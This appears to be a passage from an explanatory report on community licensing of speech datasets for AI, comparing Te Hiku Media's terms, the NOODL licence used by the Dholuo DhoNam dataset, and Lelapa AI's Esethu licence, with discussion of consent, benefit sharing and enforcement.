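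The Rongo terms resemble broad consent, since users agree once to a range of uses and trust someone else to stay within it. But a biobank's committee reviews other people's research, while Te Hiku Media both decides how to use the recordings and builds the models. It is accountable through its ties to the five iwi rather than through a separate committee.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) express similar aims more generally. They are not a licence, so a community that adopts them still has to decide who may use its recordings and on what terms. Mozilla Data Collective lets dataset owners make that decision. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* reports that they can set their own licence and choose whether to charge. According to its terms, the platform doesn't yet handle payments.

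### A licence with different terms for richer countries

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) places more requirements on users in richer countries. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) explain why they developed it. Under an ordinary open licence, a large technology company and a small African start-up get the same recordings on the same terms, but the company has the computers, staff and money to turn them into a product first. The community whose voices were recorded may then have to pay for that product.

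DhoNam, the first dataset to use NOODL, has 51 hours of Dholuo speech from 59 adults. Dholuo has more than four million speakers, mostly in western Kenya. According to Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), each contributor agreed to take part after learning about the intended use and the licence. Community representatives also helped choose the licence, so the collective decision added to individual consent rather than replacing it.

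Descriptions of NOODL differ, so it is hard to tell what the licence requires. The table includes descriptions from *NOODL*, by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that helped develop the licence, and from *noodl. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026).

| Description | Users in developing countries | Users in richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Okorie and Omino | Share adaptations under NOODL; sell products only outside the developing world | Share in the same way and provide a benefit the community asks for |
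| CIPIT | Share under NOODL and keep the data within developing countries | Provide royalties or other benefits |
| Tarkowski | Follow terms like those of Creative Commons, with no general limit on commercial use | Provide a benefit before using the data |
| DhoNam datasheet | "Invited" to share under a similar licence | "Encouraged" to form partnerships that benefit contributors |

If Okorie and Omino's account is right, a Kenyan start-up couldn't sell a Dholuo voice assistant to Dholuo speakers, which would hurt the kind of business the licence is meant to help. The datasheet creates the opposite problem, because a foreign company could read "encouraged" and conclude that it owes the community nothing. The Maseno centre could fix this by naming the benefit it requires, such as a fee, scholarships or free computing time.

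The datasheet also forbids cloning the speakers' voices but lists training speech synthesis among the intended uses. A developer could train a synthesiser without breaking this rule by giving it a voice that belongs to none of the speakers, but contributors and developers shouldn't have to work that out for themselves.

Sharing benefits also requires records of who contributed. NOODL's creators promote a "split sheet" that lists contributors, their roles and their percentage shares. The sheet would help divide any money fairly, but publishing a speaker's name on it would undermine DhoNam's ban on identifying speakers, so it should stay private.

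### Who speaks for the community?

The people who chose DhoNam's licence can't claim to represent millions of Dholuo speakers, but they don't need to if they are only setting terms for recordings that they and the other contributors made. Their claim to set terms is weaker if they try to control what other speakers do with their own voices. Te Hiku Media has a better claim to speak for the five iwi it belongs to, but other iwi may want different terms. Te Hiku Media's ban on using its tools to build Māori datasets doesn't stop those iwi from using other tools.

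*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes meaningful participation as a ladder on which people must first be informed, then be able to consent, and finally have the power to shape the result. A consent form usually takes contributors only to the second step, but a community workshop can take those who attend to the third.

Some members will prefer open release, and Dholuo speakers have already taken part in openly licensed projects. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* includes 120 hours of public-domain Dholuo recordings from 46 speakers. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* also lists Dholuo among the WAXAL dataset's languages. A company that dislikes NOODL's terms can use those recordings instead, which reduces the community's bargaining power.

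That is frustrating for supporters of NOODL, but it doesn't justify stopping an adult from donating ordinary sentences in her own voice. A community has a stronger case for controlling stories, songs and other inherited knowledge, because these never belonged only to the person who recorded them. A community should also respect a member's refusal, even if everyone else wants her to take part.

Advocates of open data object that such licences close off a shared resource. Omino replies that communities are willing to share, but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Another objection is practical, since even some standard Creative Commons licences can't be combined in one published dataset (van Gassen, 2026, *Open but Incompatible*). Each new licence that requires users to share on the same terms could make this worse, especially for small local teams that need to pool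 scarce recordings. Okorie and Omino accept that another licence may add to the confusion and call for tools that check which licences are compatible.

Dividing the world into two groups of countries also produces odd results. Tarkowski notes that Chinese companies don't have to provide benefits under NOODL, although China has some of the largest AI developers. The South African lab Lelapa AI chose instead to separate Africa from everywhere else in its Esethu licence, which Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) applied to a corpus of isiXhosa speech. A fee based on a company's revenue might better serve the purpose of both licences, though the community would have to check the figures.

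Enforcement is the hardest problem. Under Mozilla Data Collective's terms, the dataset's owner has to enforce the licence, and the platform has no duty to monitor users. Okorie and Omino admit that owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take action against them. They want governments to set standards for how AI developers use other people's data. Tarkowski writes that NOODL's creators also rely on outreach. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report after supporting the licence's development. He describes the benefit-sharing system as not fully developed, and as of April 2026 he knew of only one dataset that used the licence.

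Collective terms are most likely to work on companies that need a good relationship with the community, perhaps because they want more recordings or local customers. Even then, a community has more leverage before it releases the recordings, because withholding the files until a company pays the fee or signs an agreement is much easier than proving later that the company trained a model on them.
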